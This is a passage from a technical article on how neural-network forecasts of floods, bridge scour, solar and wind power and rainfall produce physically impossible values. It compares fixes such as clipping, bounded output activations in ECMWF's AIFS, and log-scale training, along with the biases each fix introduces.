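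Alam and colleagues also fitted a conventional formula that multiplies four ratios raised to fixed powers. None of the ratios can be negative, so the formula cannot give a negative scour depth. The radial basis function network has no such guarantee, but it was more accurate in validation, with a typical error of 0.131 compared with 0.195 for the formula.

For scour, the direction of an error matters as much as its size, because a prediction that is too low can lead to a foundation that is too shallow. The reported measures can mislead. Alam and colleagues define the mean percentage error as the average of (measured − predicted) / measured, so a negative value means the predictions are too high on average. Yet they interpret their negative values, such as −6.5% for the network they rate best, as underestimation. Their mean absolute deviation measures how far the predictions lie from their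 own average, so it is not a measure of error.

Two other recent studies use decision trees and similar methods instead of neural networks, but their data show how close to zero scour depths can be. The 569 laboratory measurements in *Interpretable machine learning for bridge-pier scour prediction and flood resilience* range from 3 mm to 1.41 m, and half are below about 10 cm. The study's most accurate model adds up corrections from many decision trees, so unlike a random forest, it can predict a depth below the smallest in its training data. In 90% of test cases, its prediction was between 3 cm too high and 5 cm too low. A prediction 5 cm too low would be −3 cm if the true depth were 2 cm.

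Uzun and Kumcu (2025), in *Prediction of Time Variation of Local Scour Depth at Bridge Abutments*, compared seven methods on 3,275 measurements of how scour deepens over time at abutments, the supports at the ends of a bridge. In their published replies to reviewers, they say they discarded records with physically implausible values, including any scour depth that was not greater than zero. This keeps impossible values out of the training data but does not limit the predictions. Their two most accurate methods, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour method, average measured depths and so cannot return a negative one. Their linear regression, which explained only 45% of the variation in scour depth, has no such limit and could easily return a negative depth early in a flood, when the hole has barely begun to form.

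### How an impossible value causes harm

Lan and colleagues observed direct damage to forecasts, but only in simulation. The other harms described here are potential harms, inferred from how programs calculate and how people use the results rather than from reported accidents.

**Division by depth.** Many water models store momentum, here the product of depth and velocity, and recover the velocity by division:

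v = m / h,

where m is the momentum and h the depth. If m is 0.02 m²/s, the velocity is 2 m/s at a depth of 0.01 m and 20 m/s at a depth of 0.001 m. At a depth of −0.001 m it is −20 m/s. An error of 2 mm in depth has turned a fast current into an equally fast one in the opposite direction.

The false velocity can then destabilise the simulation. Many simulations stay stable only if the water crosses no more than about one cell per time step:

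Δt ≤ Δx / v_max,

where Δt is the time step, Δx the width of a cell and v_max the highest velocity. With cells 10 m wide and a velocity of 2 m/s, the step can be up to 5 s long. At 20 m/s it can be only 0.5 s. If the program keeps the 5 s step, the errors can grow from one step to the next until the results are useless.

Adding a tiny constant to the depth before dividing reliably prevents division by zero only if the depth cannot be negative. Lan and colleagues add 0.000001 in their network, which is safe because its design prevents negative depths. In a network that allows them, a depth of −0.000001 would make the sum zero, and the division would fail.

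When Lan and colleagues tested the two standard designs, the ResNet's forecasts became unstable and the FNO's became distorted near the edge of the water. They attribute both problems to negative depths. Neither network divides by depth, since each predicts depth and momentum directly, so the problems more likely arise because a negative depth, once fed back in, is unlike any input in the training data. Removing negative depths and restoring the total volume after each step cut the average depth error by 87% for the ResNet but only 8% for the FNO, whose negative depths were rarer and much smaller.

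The damage also depends on how strongly the predicted quantity affects the rest of a simulation. Harder and colleagues had not yet run their aerosol surrogate inside a climate model, but they did not expect it to crash one, because aerosols have little influence on large-scale air movements. They note that surrogates for convection, the rising of warm, moist air, could cause a crash.

**Square roots and logarithms.** A negative number has no real square root or logarithm. Engineers who study scour often use the Froude number, which compares the speed of the water with the speed of waves on its surface:

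Fr = V / √(g h),

where V is the speed of the water and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 2 m/s and a depth of 0.5 m, the Froude number is 0.9. If a flood network supplies a depth of −0.03 m, the formula has no real answer. Logarithms cause the same trouble in a rollout. Harder and colleagues also tried training on logarithms of their variables, and a negative mass from one step would have no logarithm in the next.

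Some programs stop with an error at this point, while others continue with the value NaN ("not a number"). Any sum that includes NaN is also NaN, so if a network passes information between neighbouring cells, NaN can spread from one cell to a larger area with every step. A comparison such as "greater than 0.30 m" is false for NaN, so a program that marks cells as flooded above that depth will leave the NaN cells unmarked, and the map will show them as dry.

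Negative depths also lower the total volume of floodwater, and the error is hard to notice in the sum. Half the polygons in the Forlì map cover 25 hectares or more. Without the network's correction, a predicted depth of −0.03 m over 25 hectares would subtract 7,500 m³ from the total. Someone who used that total to decide how many pumps to send would plan for too little water.

A prediction can become a setpoint, the target value that a controller tries to reach. Yu and colleagues warn that programs which receive a predicted path often assume that a vehicle can follow it. Suppose a driverless car with 2.7 m between its axles receives a path that needs a steering angle of 0.93 radians, but its wheels turn no further than 0.5. The path has a turning radius of 2.0 m, but the car's tightest turn has a radius of 4.9 m, so the car will swing wide, perhaps into another lane. Yu and colleagues do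 not claim that their system is ready for onboard real-time control.

The way a device stores numbers can make a small violation much larger. Some industrial controllers store a setpoint in a 16-bit field that holds whole numbers from 0 to 65,535. If a program writes −1 to this field without a check, the controller reads 65,535 and could run a pump at full speed when it should be off.

An impossible value can be most dangerous after someone has changed it to a believable one. Suppose the foundation of a bridge pier reaches 2.0 m into the riverbed, and a flood washes out a hole 1.2 m deep around it. If a network predicts a scour depth of −0.1 m and an engineer reads this as zero, the foundation appears to have its full 2.0 m of support when only 0.8 m is left. Changing −0.1 m to zero barely reduces the error, but it removes the only visible sign that the prediction was wrong.

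Such a large error is unlikely for small laboratory piers but more likely when engineers apply the same model to a full-size bridge. In *Interpretable machine learning for bridge-pier scour prediction and flood resilience*, half the laboratory piers were less than about 11 cm wide, and the researchers applied the models to a bridge over the Knik River in Alaska. They predicted the scour at each pier under four extreme scenarios and kept the largest depth. This protects against a single negative prediction, as long as the model gives a sound prediction for at least one of the other severe scenarios.

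## What does clipping fix, and what does it hide?

The simplest remedy is to let the network make its prediction and correct it afterwards. Clipping replaces a value outside the allowed range with the nearest allowed value. For a quantity that only has to be zero or more, the clipped prediction is

c = max(0, ŷ),

where ŷ is the raw output. For a quantity with a lower limit l and an upper limit u, it is

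c = min(u, max(l, ŷ)).

Clipping changes the car park's −0.03 m to zero and leaves the 0.42 m beside the river unchanged. In *Dynamic Energy Management*, Moehle, Busseti and colleagues (2019) clip forecasts at both limits for a West Texas wind farm whose output lies between 0 and 16 MW. A forecast of −0.5 MW would become 0, and one of 17 MW would become 16. Their forecasts come from linear regression instead of a neural network, but clipping works the same way for both because it uses only the finished prediction. An engineer can therefore add it to any model without retraining, whereas a bounded output layer has to be in place during training.

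### Clipping solar and wind forecasts

In *Outperforming Self-Attention Mechanisms in Solar Irradiance Forecasting via Physics-Guided Neural Networks*, Abdullah and Mohammed (2026) use a network to predict the next hour's sunlight in Omdurman, Sudan, from 15 inputs for each of the past 24 hours. The network's last layer is linear, so its predictions can be negative. Abdullah and Mohammed warn that this may happen occasionally but don't say how often. They apply one-sided clipping, max(0, ŷ), to every forecast, so negative values become zero.

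At night, clipping negative sunlight forecasts to zero removes only some of the impossible values. The true sunlight is zero, so a forecast of +5 W/m² is as impossible as one of −5 W/m², but clipping leaves the positive forecast unchanged. One of the network's inputs is an estimate of the sunlight under a clear sky, which is zero whenever the sun is below the horizon, so a program could use it to set the forecast to zero at night.

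Meisenbacher and colleagues use a varying limit of this kind for their wind turbines. Their rules keep the forecast between zero and the rated 1,500 kW, and set it to zero if the forecast wind speed reaches 25 m/s, the turbines' shutdown or "cut-out" speed:

c = 0 if v̂ ≥ 25 m/s,

c = min(1500, max(0, ŷ)) otherwise,

where v̂ is the forecast wind speed at the height of the turbine's hub. They apply these rules to six kinds of model, four of them neural networks.

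The published clipping formula leaves forecasts strictly between 0 and 1,500 kW unchanged, lowers anything above 1,500 kW to 1,500 kW, and sets everything else to zero. Taken literally, it changes a forecast of exactly 1,500 kW to zero. Applying it twice would therefore change 1,600 kW first to 1,500 kW and then to zero.

### Why clipping cannot worsen a valid case

If the true value is within the allowed range, clipping never increases the error of a single prediction. Let y be the true value, with l ≤ y ≤ u. If the raw output is also within the range, clipping does nothing. If the raw output is below l, then c = l and

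ŷ < l ≤ y, so |c − y| = y − l < y − ŷ = |ŷ − y|.

If the true value lies within the physical bounds, clipping a prediction that falls outside them moves it closer to the true value. Since clipping does not increase any individual error, it cannot increase the mean absolute error or the mean squared error for any network.

The proof requires only that the true value lies between the limits. Limits that are too loose therefore cannot make a forecast worse, although they correct less. For example, a wind farm's full capacity is still a safe upper limit when two of its turbines are out of service. A limit that is too tight can exclude the true value, and clipping to it can then make the forecast worse.

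The cut-out rule can fail in this way because it depends on the forecast wind speed. If the forecast is 26 m/s but the real wind speed is 24 m/s, the turbine runs at its full 1,500 kW, and the rule changes a correct power forecast of 1,500 kW to zero. In the data of Meisenbacher and colleagues, the measured wind speed never reached 25 m/s, so there were no real storm shutdowns and their results cannot show whether the rule helps.

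The guarantee also fails if the reference values are outside the range. If a network correctly predicts a pyranometer's night-time reading of −2 W/m², clipping it to zero adds an error of 2 W/m². Abdullah and Mohammed avoid this by cleaning their data before training. They treat negative sunlight values as missing, fill small gaps from the neighbouring hours, and set night-time values to zero.

The guarantee also does not cover quantities calculated from several predictions. Suppose two neighbouring cells have true depths of 0.10 m and 0.05 m, and the network predicts −0.01 m and −0.06 m. Clipping to zero moves both predictions closer to the true depths, but it changes the predicted difference between the cells from the correct 0.05 m to zero.

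### The false water that clipping adds

Clipping can also make an average or a total less accurate, even though it improves every value it changes. In a dry cell, for example, the network's errors in water depth might follow a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.10 m. Half the raw outputs are then negative, and setting them to zero halves the mean squared error, from 0.010 to 0.005 m². But the positive errors remain, with no negative ones to cancel them, so the average predicted depth rises from 0 to 0.04 m. Over a square kilometre of dry ground, this would make the predicted volume of water 40,000 m³ too high.

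For a raw output with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average after clipping at zero is

E[max(0, ŷ)] = μ Φ(μ/σ) + σ φ(μ/σ),

where φ(z) = e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) is the height of the standard normal curve at z and Φ(z) is again the share of the distribution below z. The formula comes from averaging the positive values and counting the rest as zero. For a dry cell, μ = 0 and the average is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. The table shows what happens at other depths if the raw errors average zero and σ is 0.10 m.

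| True depth | Average prediction after clipping | Root-mean-square error before clipping | Root-mean-square error after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0.040 m | 0.100 m | 0.071 m |
| 0.02 m | 0.051 m | 0.100 m | 0.072 m |
| 0.05 m | 0.070 m | 0.100 m | 0.077 m |
| 0.10 m | 0.108 m | 0.100 m | 0.087 m |
| 0.20 m | 0.201 m | 0.100 m | 0.098 m |

The bias from clipping almost disappears once the water is two standard deviations (2σ) deep, but on dry ground it shrinks only in proportion to σ. Clipping the predictions of a network with a σ of 0.037 m would still add about 15,000 m³ of water per square kilometre of dry ground.

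Adding up more cells does not remove the bias from clipping. If the square kilometre is divided into 10,000 dry cells of 100 m² each, with independent errors, the total volume from the raw depths would typically be within about 1,000 m³ of the correct value, zero, because positive and negative errors cancel. The clipped total would be close to 40,000 m³ every time. Errors in neighbouring cells are usually related, so a real raw total would vary more, but the bias from clipping would be the same.

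Training on squared error makes this bias hard to avoid. If the loss counts all cells equally, the average error over the training data is zero at the minimum, because otherwise changing the constant b in the last layer would reduce the loss. Clipping then raises every negative prediction to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so the average ends up too high. The quadratic curve fitted earlier to 100 m of flooded ground and 100 m of dry ground gives the correct volume of 50 m³ per metre of width, despite its negative depths. After clipping, it gives 51.5 m³, which is 3% too much.

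In a rollout, the bias can build up. Suppose a dry polygon has independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.002 m per pass over 216 passes. Clipping only once, at the end, leaves an average false depth of about 0.012 m. Clipping after every pass raises the average to about 0.022 m, because it removes negative errors before they can cancel later positive ones. A network trained with clipping in place, like the one for Forlì, can learn to compensate for some of this. Without such training, the extra water stays in the forecast unless another step, such as a balance-preserving layer, restores the total.

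Clipping at an upper limit causes the opposite bias. If a turbine is running at its full 1,500 kW and the forecast errors have a standard deviation of 100 kW, the average clipped forecast is 1,460 kW. For 100 such turbines, the total forecast would be 4 MW too low.

### Why some measurement programmes keep negative values

Some organisations that publish measurements keep small negative values to avoid this bias. Satellites measure aerosol optical depth, which describes how much particles in the air weaken light passing through. The true value cannot be negative, but measurements over land are accurate to within 0.05 at best, so in very clean air the result can be anywhere from −0.05 to 0.05. According to NASA's *Dark Target Aerosol Products User's Guide*, the data include values down to −0.05 over land and −0.10 over the ocean, because removing them would bias long-term statistics upwards.

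NASA advises people to include the negative values when they calculate long-term statistics. For a single measurement, they can treat a negative value as "very clean" and set it to zero if that suits the application. NASA also publishes a related product, Deep Blue, with values from 0 to 5. A third product combines the two and, over land, averages them where they are of equal quality. Values of −0.04 and 0 would give −0.02, so the combined data can still contain negative values.

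Deleting negative predictions biases the average more than clipping them does. In the dry cell with a σ of 0.10 m, the positive predictions average 0.08 m, twice the average after clipping.

Air-quality monitors provide a real counterpart to the dry cell. Jiang, Akter and colleagues (2023), in *On thresholds for controlling negative particle (PM2.5) readings in air quality reporting*, studied fine-particle monitors at 30 stations in New South Wales, Australia. Once a year, technicians fit each monitor with a filter that removes particles from the incoming air, so the correct reading is zero. Over 1,332 hours of these tests, the hourly readings averaged 0.9 µg/m³ with a standard deviation of 4.3, and ranged from −21.1 to 26.4. If the readings followed a normal distribution, clipping them at zero would raise the average to about 2.2 µg/m³. That increase of 1.3 µg/m³ is about a sixth of Australia's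 annual limit at the time, 8 µg/m³. The effect on a real annual average would be smaller, because outdoor air is rarely so clean.

The monitoring network used to reject hourly readings below −2.5 µg/m³. Jiang and colleagues compared this threshold with four lower ones on five years of data. At a typical station, the old threshold removed roughly 3 to 6% of the hourly readings in a year, while a threshold of −10 µg/m³ removed less than 1%. The old threshold gave slightly higher annual averages but did not change the number of days above the daily limit of 25 µg/m³, because very polluted days have few or no negative hourly readings. Jiang and colleagues recommended −10 µg/m³, which still rejects readings too low to be ordinary noise. They also note that some optical instruments are built to set negative results to zero to avoid complaints from users, a practice they call incorrect.

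The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accepts negative readings for gases too. EPA's *Reporting Negative Values for Criteria Pollutant Gaseous Monitors to AQS* (2016) sets the lowest values that its national database accepts at −4 parts per billion (ppb) for sulphur dioxide and ozone, −5 ppb for nitrogen dioxide, and −0.4 parts per million for carbon monoxide. Previously, the limit depended on the smallest amount each type of monitor could detect. An old monitor with a detection limit of 2 ppb could report −2 ppb, but a better one with a detection limit of 0.5 ppb could report nothing below −0.5 ppb. The database rejected so many readings that the records had gaps. EPA's own rules also allowed a monitor's reading for clean air to drift further below zero (zero drift) than some of the old limits did.

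An engineer can do the same with a flood map by displaying the clipped depths but calculating the total volume from the raw depths. This works only if the errors in the raw depths average close to zero, which the engineer can check on test data.

### What the clipped value hides

Clipping also discards the size of the violation. Raw outputs of −0.001 m and −3 m both become zero, so the two cells look the same on the finished map. The first is ordinary error, but the second may come from inputs unlike the training data. With a σ of 0.10 m, ordinary error on dry ground would produce a value below −0.5 m only about 3 times in 10 million. A program that stores the raw output beside the clipped one can use large violations to trigger an alarm.

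Clipping can also disable a later check. Abdullah and Mohammed describe night as the hours when their clear-sky estimate falls below zero, but the formula for that estimate already replaces negative values with zero. A program written literally from this description would never find any night-time hours. The test has to look for values equal to zero, or use the sun's height before clipping.

Scores can also be misleading if it is unclear whether they describe raw or clipped predictions. On a map with 95% dry cells, where the raw errors have a standard deviation of 0.10 m everywhere, clipping lowers the root-mean-square error from 0.10 m to about 0.07 m without changing the network. If two research teams have identical networks, but one scores raw outputs and the other scores clipped ones, the second team's network can appear almost 30% more accurate.

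For the Omdurman network, Abdullah and Mohammed report a root-mean-square error of 19.53 W/m², compared with 30.64 W/m² for a more complex network. They define the error with the symbol for the raw prediction, which suggests that they scored the forecasts before clipping them, but they don't say so explicitly. Publishing the scores from before and after clipping would have shown how much clipping changed the error.

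### Clipping a prediction interval

Eikeland, Hovem and colleagues (2022) published scores from before and after clipping in *Probabilistic Forecasts of Wind Power Generation in Regions with Complex Topography*. They forecast the output of a Norwegian wind farm with a capacity of 54 MW. For each of the next 36 hours, their network predicts the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution. The researchers use this distribution to calculate a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the true output 95% of the time. A normal distribution has no upper limit, and the upper end of the interval often exceeded 54 MW. The researchers replaced those values with 54 MW.

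They scored the intervals with a measure based on

S = (U − L) + 40 × (distance by which the true value misses the interval),

where L and U are the lower and upper ends. A lower score is better. Clipping U at 54 MW makes the interval narrower and cannot cause a miss, since the farm never produces more than 54 MW. The score can therefore only improve, for the same reason that clipping cannot worsen a single valid prediction. The share of true values inside the interval stayed the same.

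The size of the improvement is less certain. The average of S, divided by a constant, fell 54%, from 2.53 to 1.16, while a second score fell 35%, from 0.020 to 0.013. For a 95% interval, the two formulas differ only by a constant factor, so both scores should have fallen by the same percentage. The first score is about 127 times the second in all the study's results before clipping, but only 89 times the second after clipping, so at least one of the clipped scores is probably wrong. The scores also appear to come from a single 36-hour forecast, because the published shares of true values below the two ends of the interval, 2.7% and 97.2%, match 1 and 35 hours out of 36. In calm weather, with the whole interval below 54 MW, clipping its upper end would have changed nothing.

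Even the smaller improvement implies that roughly a third or more of the original interval's average width was above the farm's capacity. Clipping makes the interval look precise, but it hides the evidence that a normal distribution described the farm's output poorly near full power.

Clipping distorts an interval less than it distorts an average because it never reverses the order of two values. If 97.5% of a model's simulated outcomes are below 60 MW, clipping all the outcomes at 54 MW moves that boundary to 54 MW and doesn't change any boundary already below 54 MW. Likewise, the median prediction for the dry cell is still zero after clipping, even though the average is 0.04 m.

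If the network predicts 56 to 64 MW when the upper limit is 54 MW, the whole interval is impossible. If the program clips only the upper end, the upper bound becomes 54 MW, which is below the lower bound of 56 MW. If it clips both ends, the interval becomes 54 to 54 MW, which has no width and makes the forecast look completely certain.

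## Can the output layer rule out impossible values?

An output layer can rule out every value beyond a fixed bound, whatever the inputs. Clipping does the same for finished predictions, but an output layer applies the bound during training as well, so the network learns with the bound in place. The last layer still computes a weighted sum z, which can be any number. A function g, the output activation, then turns that sum into the prediction:

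ŷ = g(z).

If g never returns a negative number, the network cannot predict a negative depth, even for inputs far outside its training range.

The choice of g also affects how the network learns. For a single example, the squared error changes with z at the rate

dL/dz = 2(ŷ − y) g′(z),

where g′(z) is the slope of g at z. Training moves z against this gradient. Where g is flat, the slope is zero and training makes no correction, however large the error.

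### Five output activations

In the table, S(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and l and u are the lower and upper limits.

| Activation | Formula | Range | Slope | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, z) | 0 and above | 1 above zero, 0 below | No correction when z is negative |
| Softplus | ln(1 + e^z) | Above 0 | S(z) | Never exactly zero, so dry cells hold a little water |
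| Exponential | e^z | Above 0 | e^z | Small errors in z become large errors in the prediction |
| Scaled sigmoid | l + (u − l) S(z) | Between l and u | (u − l) S(z)(1 − S(z)) | Never reaches either limit and learns slowly near both |
| HardTanh | min(1, max(0, z)) | 0 to 1 | 1 inside the range, 0 outside | No correction when z is outside the range |

With an exponential output, exp(z), an error in z multiplies the prediction. If z is too high by 0.5, the prediction is 1.65 times the correct value, and if z is too high by 3, it is about 20 times the correct value. Errors as large as 3 are most likely when the network extrapolates beyond its training data.

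A scaled sigmoid has the opposite problem, because the curve is almost flat near its limits. For a turbine rated at 1,500 kW, the prediction reaches 1,499 kW when z is about 7.3. If the turbine has stopped and the true output is zero, the gradient of the squared error with respect to z is about 562,500 at a prediction of 750 kW, but only about 3,000 at 1,499 kW. The error is about twice as large at the higher prediction, but the correction is almost 190 times weaker.

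ReLU and HardTanh can return their limits exactly, which suits cases such as dry ground and turbines at full power, where the true value is at a limit. Some networks also have an unintended limit. For example, certain streamflow networks cannot predict flows above a maximum value.

### How a ReLU differs from clipping

A ReLU has the same formula as clipping at zero, but training with it can produce a different network from training without it. Suppose three cells in a row, at x = 0, 1 and 2, have true depths of 0, 0 and 0.30 metres, and the model computes z = mx + b, where m and b are its only adjustable numbers.

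| Method | z in the three cells | Predicted depths | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | −0.05, 0.10, 0.25 m | −0.05, 0.10, 0.25 m | 0.071 m |
| Straight line, clipped after training | −0.05, 0.10, 0.25 m | 0, 0.10, 0.25 m | 0.065 m |
| ReLU during training | −0.30, 0, 0.30 m | 0, 0, 0.30 m | 0 m |

The ReLU changes a value of −0.30 m in the first cell, which is dry, to zero. The value then adds nothing to the loss, so the line can be steep enough to fit all three cells. Without the ReLU, it would add as much to the loss as a prediction of 0.30 m of water in that cell.

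Training with a ReLU output also reduces the false water that clipping adds. In a dry cell where the raw errors have a standard deviation of 0.10 m, clipping after training leaves an average predicted depth of 0.04 m. A network trained with a ReLU can lower the average of z, the value before the ReLU, to −0.20 m in that cell without increasing the loss, which brings the average predicted depth below 1 mm.

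The drawback of this freedom is that the data no longer determine a single answer. A steeper line, with z = −0.70, −0.20 and 0.30 m, fits the three cells just as well. Halfway between the second and third cells, the first line predicts 0.15 m of water and the steeper one predicts 0.05 m.

Training can also get stuck. If it starts with z = −0.10 m in all three cells, every prediction and every slope is zero, so m and b never change, even though the prediction for the third cell is 0.30 m too low. A large network rarely fails so completely, because its cells share weights and a correction from one wet cell can raise z in others. But a wet cell with a negative z contributes no correction.

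### Bounds in the wrong place

A ReLU sets its limit at zero in whatever units the network uses, and those are often not metres. Suppose an engineer standardises depth by subtracting a mean of 2 m and dividing by a standard deviation of 1 m. The program converts the network's output back with

depth = 2 + 1 × output.

A ReLU on the output layer keeps the network's output at zero or more. If the network predicts depths standardised with a mean of 2 m and a standard deviation of 1 m, an output of zero means 2 m, so the network can never predict a depth below 2 m. The correct lower limit in standardised units is −2, which corresponds to a depth of 0 m.

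If the mean depth is 2 m, anyone who looks at the map will notice the mistake. The mistake is harder to spot when the mean is 0.10 m, but it still covers all dry ground with 0.10 m of water, or 100,000 m³ per square kilometre. The simplest remedy is to divide by the standard deviation without subtracting the mean, so that zero depth remains zero. Moldovan and colleagues do this for every AIFS output that has a ReLU.

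Softplus outputs ln 2, or about 0.69, when its input z is zero, so a network that works in metres would predict 0.69 m of water at those points. An ordinary network can learn to make z strongly negative on dry ground, but z has to reach −6.9 to bring the predicted depth down to 1 mm.

A network that adds a correction to a base map has less room to do this. In Mirhoseini's flood surrogate, dry land far from the water has a base depth of zero and a correction close to zero, so z is close to zero too. Mirhoseini therefore rejected softplus in favour of a function that leaves zero unchanged:

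s = base depth + g × M × correction,

predicted depth = max(0, s).

Here g is a single number between 0 and 1 that the network learns, and M is the mask that shrinks corrections on clearly dry land. If the base depth and the correction are both zero, the prediction is exactly zero. Mirhoseini did not measure how much false water softplus would have added.

An engineer who prefers a smooth function can use a sharper softplus, ln(1 + e^(100z))/100, which returns 0.007 m when z is zero. That is well below 0.05 m, the depth at which a polygon starts to count as wet in the Forlì map. However, the sharper curve is almost as flat as a ReLU when z is negative.

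The bound must also apply to the final depth, as in Mirhoseini's formula, and not to a predicted change in depth, because a real change can be negative.

### Rainfall in ECMWF's AIFS

ECMWF's weather model AIFS provides the most detailed test of these functions. ECMWF clipped negative rainfall to zero in the experimental version's forecasts, but clipping could not correct their excess of light rain. For the first operational version, released in February 2025, Moldovan and colleagues bounded 25 outputs during training.

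| Bound | Range | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 and above | Total rain and snow, runoff, total water in the air column, sunlight at the ground, humidity at 13 heights |
| HardTanh | 0 to 1 | Total cloud cover, soil moisture in two layers |
| Fraction of total rain and snow | 0 to 1 | Convective rain, snowfall |
| Fraction of total cloud cover | 0 to 1 | Low, medium and high cloud |

The fractions prevent outputs from contradicting each other. For convective rain, the formula is

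convective rain = HardTanh(z) × total rain.

If the total is 2 mm and z is 0.6, convective rain is 1.2 mm. If z is 1.5, HardTanh reduces it to 1, so convective rain is 2 mm instead of 3 mm, which would exceed the total.

This works only if both quantities use the same scale. Suppose the standard deviation is 4 mm for total rain and 2 mm for convective rain. Dividing each by its own standard deviation would turn a total of 4 mm into 1 and limit the convective value to 1, which converts back to only 2 mm. The network could then never predict that more than half the rain was convective. Moldovan and colleagues avoid this by dividing convective rain and snowfall by the standard deviation of the total.

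The bounds still allow some impossible combinations. A model could predict 10% cover each for low, medium and high cloud but 90% for total cloud, although three layers of 10% can cover at most 30% of the sky. ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* also mentions cases of rain without cloud. The bounds don't conserve the total amount of water either, because that requires a layer that adjusts several outputs together.

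### What the bound on rain changed

Rain forecasts improved by about a day on SEEPS, a score for whether forecasts correctly separate dry days, light rain and heavier rain. The new version's four-day forecast was roughly as good as the earlier version's three-day forecast. But the new version also had more training data, more variables and a different training schedule, any of which could have helped.

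To separate these effects, Moldovan and colleagues retrained the new version with the same data and settings but without the bound on total rain. In forecasts for June to August 2023, this network scored about the same as the old version. Most of the improvement in rain forecasts therefore came from the bound, although the test covers only one season.

The benefit was specific to rain. Across all variables, the new version was about 4 to 6% better than the old one, but in a separate comparison, most of the gain in upper-air forecasts was attributed to the extra training data. The new version still forecast too little heavy rain, and for totals above 10 mm a day it scored below ECMWF's physics-based model.

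*AIFS Single 1.1.0* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the study, examines where the improvement came from. In a five-day forecast, the network without the bound predicted zero or negative rain at about 10% of grid points, compared with about 30% for the network with the bound. The network without the bound predicted light rain, up to 0.5 mm in six hours, at about 60% of points, compared with about 40% for the other. Both differences are about 20 percentage points, which suggests that the network without the bound was forecasting drizzle in places that should have been dry.

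### Why the bound reduced drizzle

Moldovan and colleagues explain the drizzle by comparing two errors near zero. In the first, the true rain is zero and the network predicts −0.2 mm. In the second, the true rain is 0.45 mm and the network predicts 0.25 mm. Without a bound, the gradients are

2(−0.2 − 0) = −0.4 and 2(0.25 − 0.45) = −0.4.

Training raises both rainfall predictions by the same amount, although the first place should stay dry and the prediction for the second is too low. With a ReLU, the prediction for the dry place is already zero, and training does not raise it.

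They also argue that training pushes an unbounded network towards predicting drizzle. Near zero, the true amounts can be positive but never negative, so their average μ is above zero. For a prediction ε close to zero, the expected gradient is 2(ε − μ). It is zero only when ε = μ, a small positive amount of rain.

That second argument does not fully distinguish the two networks, because predicting the average minimises expected squared error with or without a bound. If there is a 10% chance of 1 mm of rain and otherwise none, the best single prediction is 0.1 mm for both. The bound probably helps most where rain is practically impossible. The best prediction there is zero, and a network with a ReLU can make z so negative that ordinary errors in z still leave the prediction at zero.

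HardTanh allows AIFS to forecast a cloud cover of exactly 0 or 100%, the values observers report most often, but AIFS forecasts them too rarely and intermediate values too often. This is consistent with training on squared error. When the sky will be either clear or overcast and the network cannot predict which, a value in between gives the lowest expected squared error, even if the output is bounded at 0 and 100%.

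### The hidden values below zero

Moldovan and colleagues removed the ReLU from the trained network to look at the values of z in dry places. The values were strongly negative over the Sahara and rose smoothly towards zero near areas of rain. Training with a ReLU does not directly favour one negative value over another, because the ReLU turns them all into zero, so the values need not have followed any meaningful pattern.

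They attribute the pattern to the layers that rain shares with other outputs. Training also corrects errors in humidity and total water in the air, and those corrections change the shared layers even where rain contributes no correction. In a five-day forecast, the negative values correlated at about 0.3 with the moisture variables. This supports the explanation but leaves much of the pattern unexplained, since a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only about 9% of the variation.

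These hidden values could help someone monitor the network, if the program stores them. A finished forecast shows 0 mm for both the Sahara and a place on the verge of rain, but their z values differ.

A leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by a small factor, typically 0.01, instead of replacing them with zero, so training can still raise a value that is wrongly negative, though only weakly. A z of −3 mm becomes −0.03 mm, and its squared error in a dry place falls from 9 to 0.0009. The output can again be slightly negative, so it needs clipping after training. Anemoi's *Activations*, part of the documentation for the software behind AIFS, lists a leaky version of HardTanh with the same factor of 0.01 outside both limits.

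### A rain fault within the bounds

The first operational version forecast rain day after day under clear skies at certain grid points, including one in the Fens in eastern England and one in southern Mongolia. ECMWF says the amounts were typically 1 or 2 mm a day but sometimes as much as 25 mm. No bound on rain could have prevented this fault, because all these amounts are physically possible.

ECMWF traced the fault to soil moisture, a new output in this version. Soil moisture had too much weight in training, and the network had learned a false link between it and rain. The shared layers that probably give the hidden values their pattern can also carry a fault from one output to another. ECMWF reduced the weight by a factor of 100 and retrained the network as version 1.1, and the false rain disappeared. ECMWF (2025) dates the change to 31 July 2025, while the version history in ECMWF's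 *AIFS ENS* gives 27 August.

Version 2 replaced version 1.1 on 12 May 2026, according to ECMWF. AIFS ENS, a related model that produces a range of possible forecasts, also began using the bounds that day. The earlier AIFS ENS did not have them, and ECMWF had noted tiny, apparently unphysical amounts of rain in dry regions, below about 0.1 mm in six hours. Over ten days, 0.1 mm every six hours adds up to 4 mm.

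Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that the bounds reduced these false amounts. Version 2 of AIFS ENS also has a new training loss and other changes, so its results do not isolate the effect of the bounds the way retraining AIFS Single did. They do suggest that squared error is not the only cause of false drizzle, since the earlier AIFS ENS produced it with a loss other than squared error.

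### Training on logarithms

Another way to keep predictions positive is to train the network on the logarithm of the quantity. The network predicts ln y, and the program converts the result back with an exponential, which is always positive. The conversion introduces a bias, however. If the errors in ln y follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s, and the network predicts m, then

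median of y = e^m,

mean of y = e^(m + s²/2).

When a network predicts the logarithm of a quantity, exponentiating the prediction gives the quantity's median, which is lower than its mean. If the errors on the log scale are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the ratio of median to mean is e^(−s²/2), so the predictions understate the mean by about 2% when s = 0.2, 12% when s = 0.5 and 39% when s = 1.

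The median may be a good forecast for a single cell, but it is lower than the mean, so adding up medians underestimates the expected total. If the expected volume of floodwater is 100,000 m³ and every wet cell has s = 0.5, the converted depths give a total of only about 88,000 m³.

Multiplying every prediction by e^(s²/2), which is 1.13 in this case, removes the bias if s is correct and the errors are normal. If the errors may not be normal, an engineer can instead multiply by the average of e^r over a validation set, where r = ln y − m is the error for each example. Either way, a single factor for the whole map will be too small where errors are larger than usual and too large where they are smaller.

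This bias comes from calculating the loss on logarithms. A network with an exponential output activation, trained to minimise squared error in metres, estimates the mean and so needs no correction factor.

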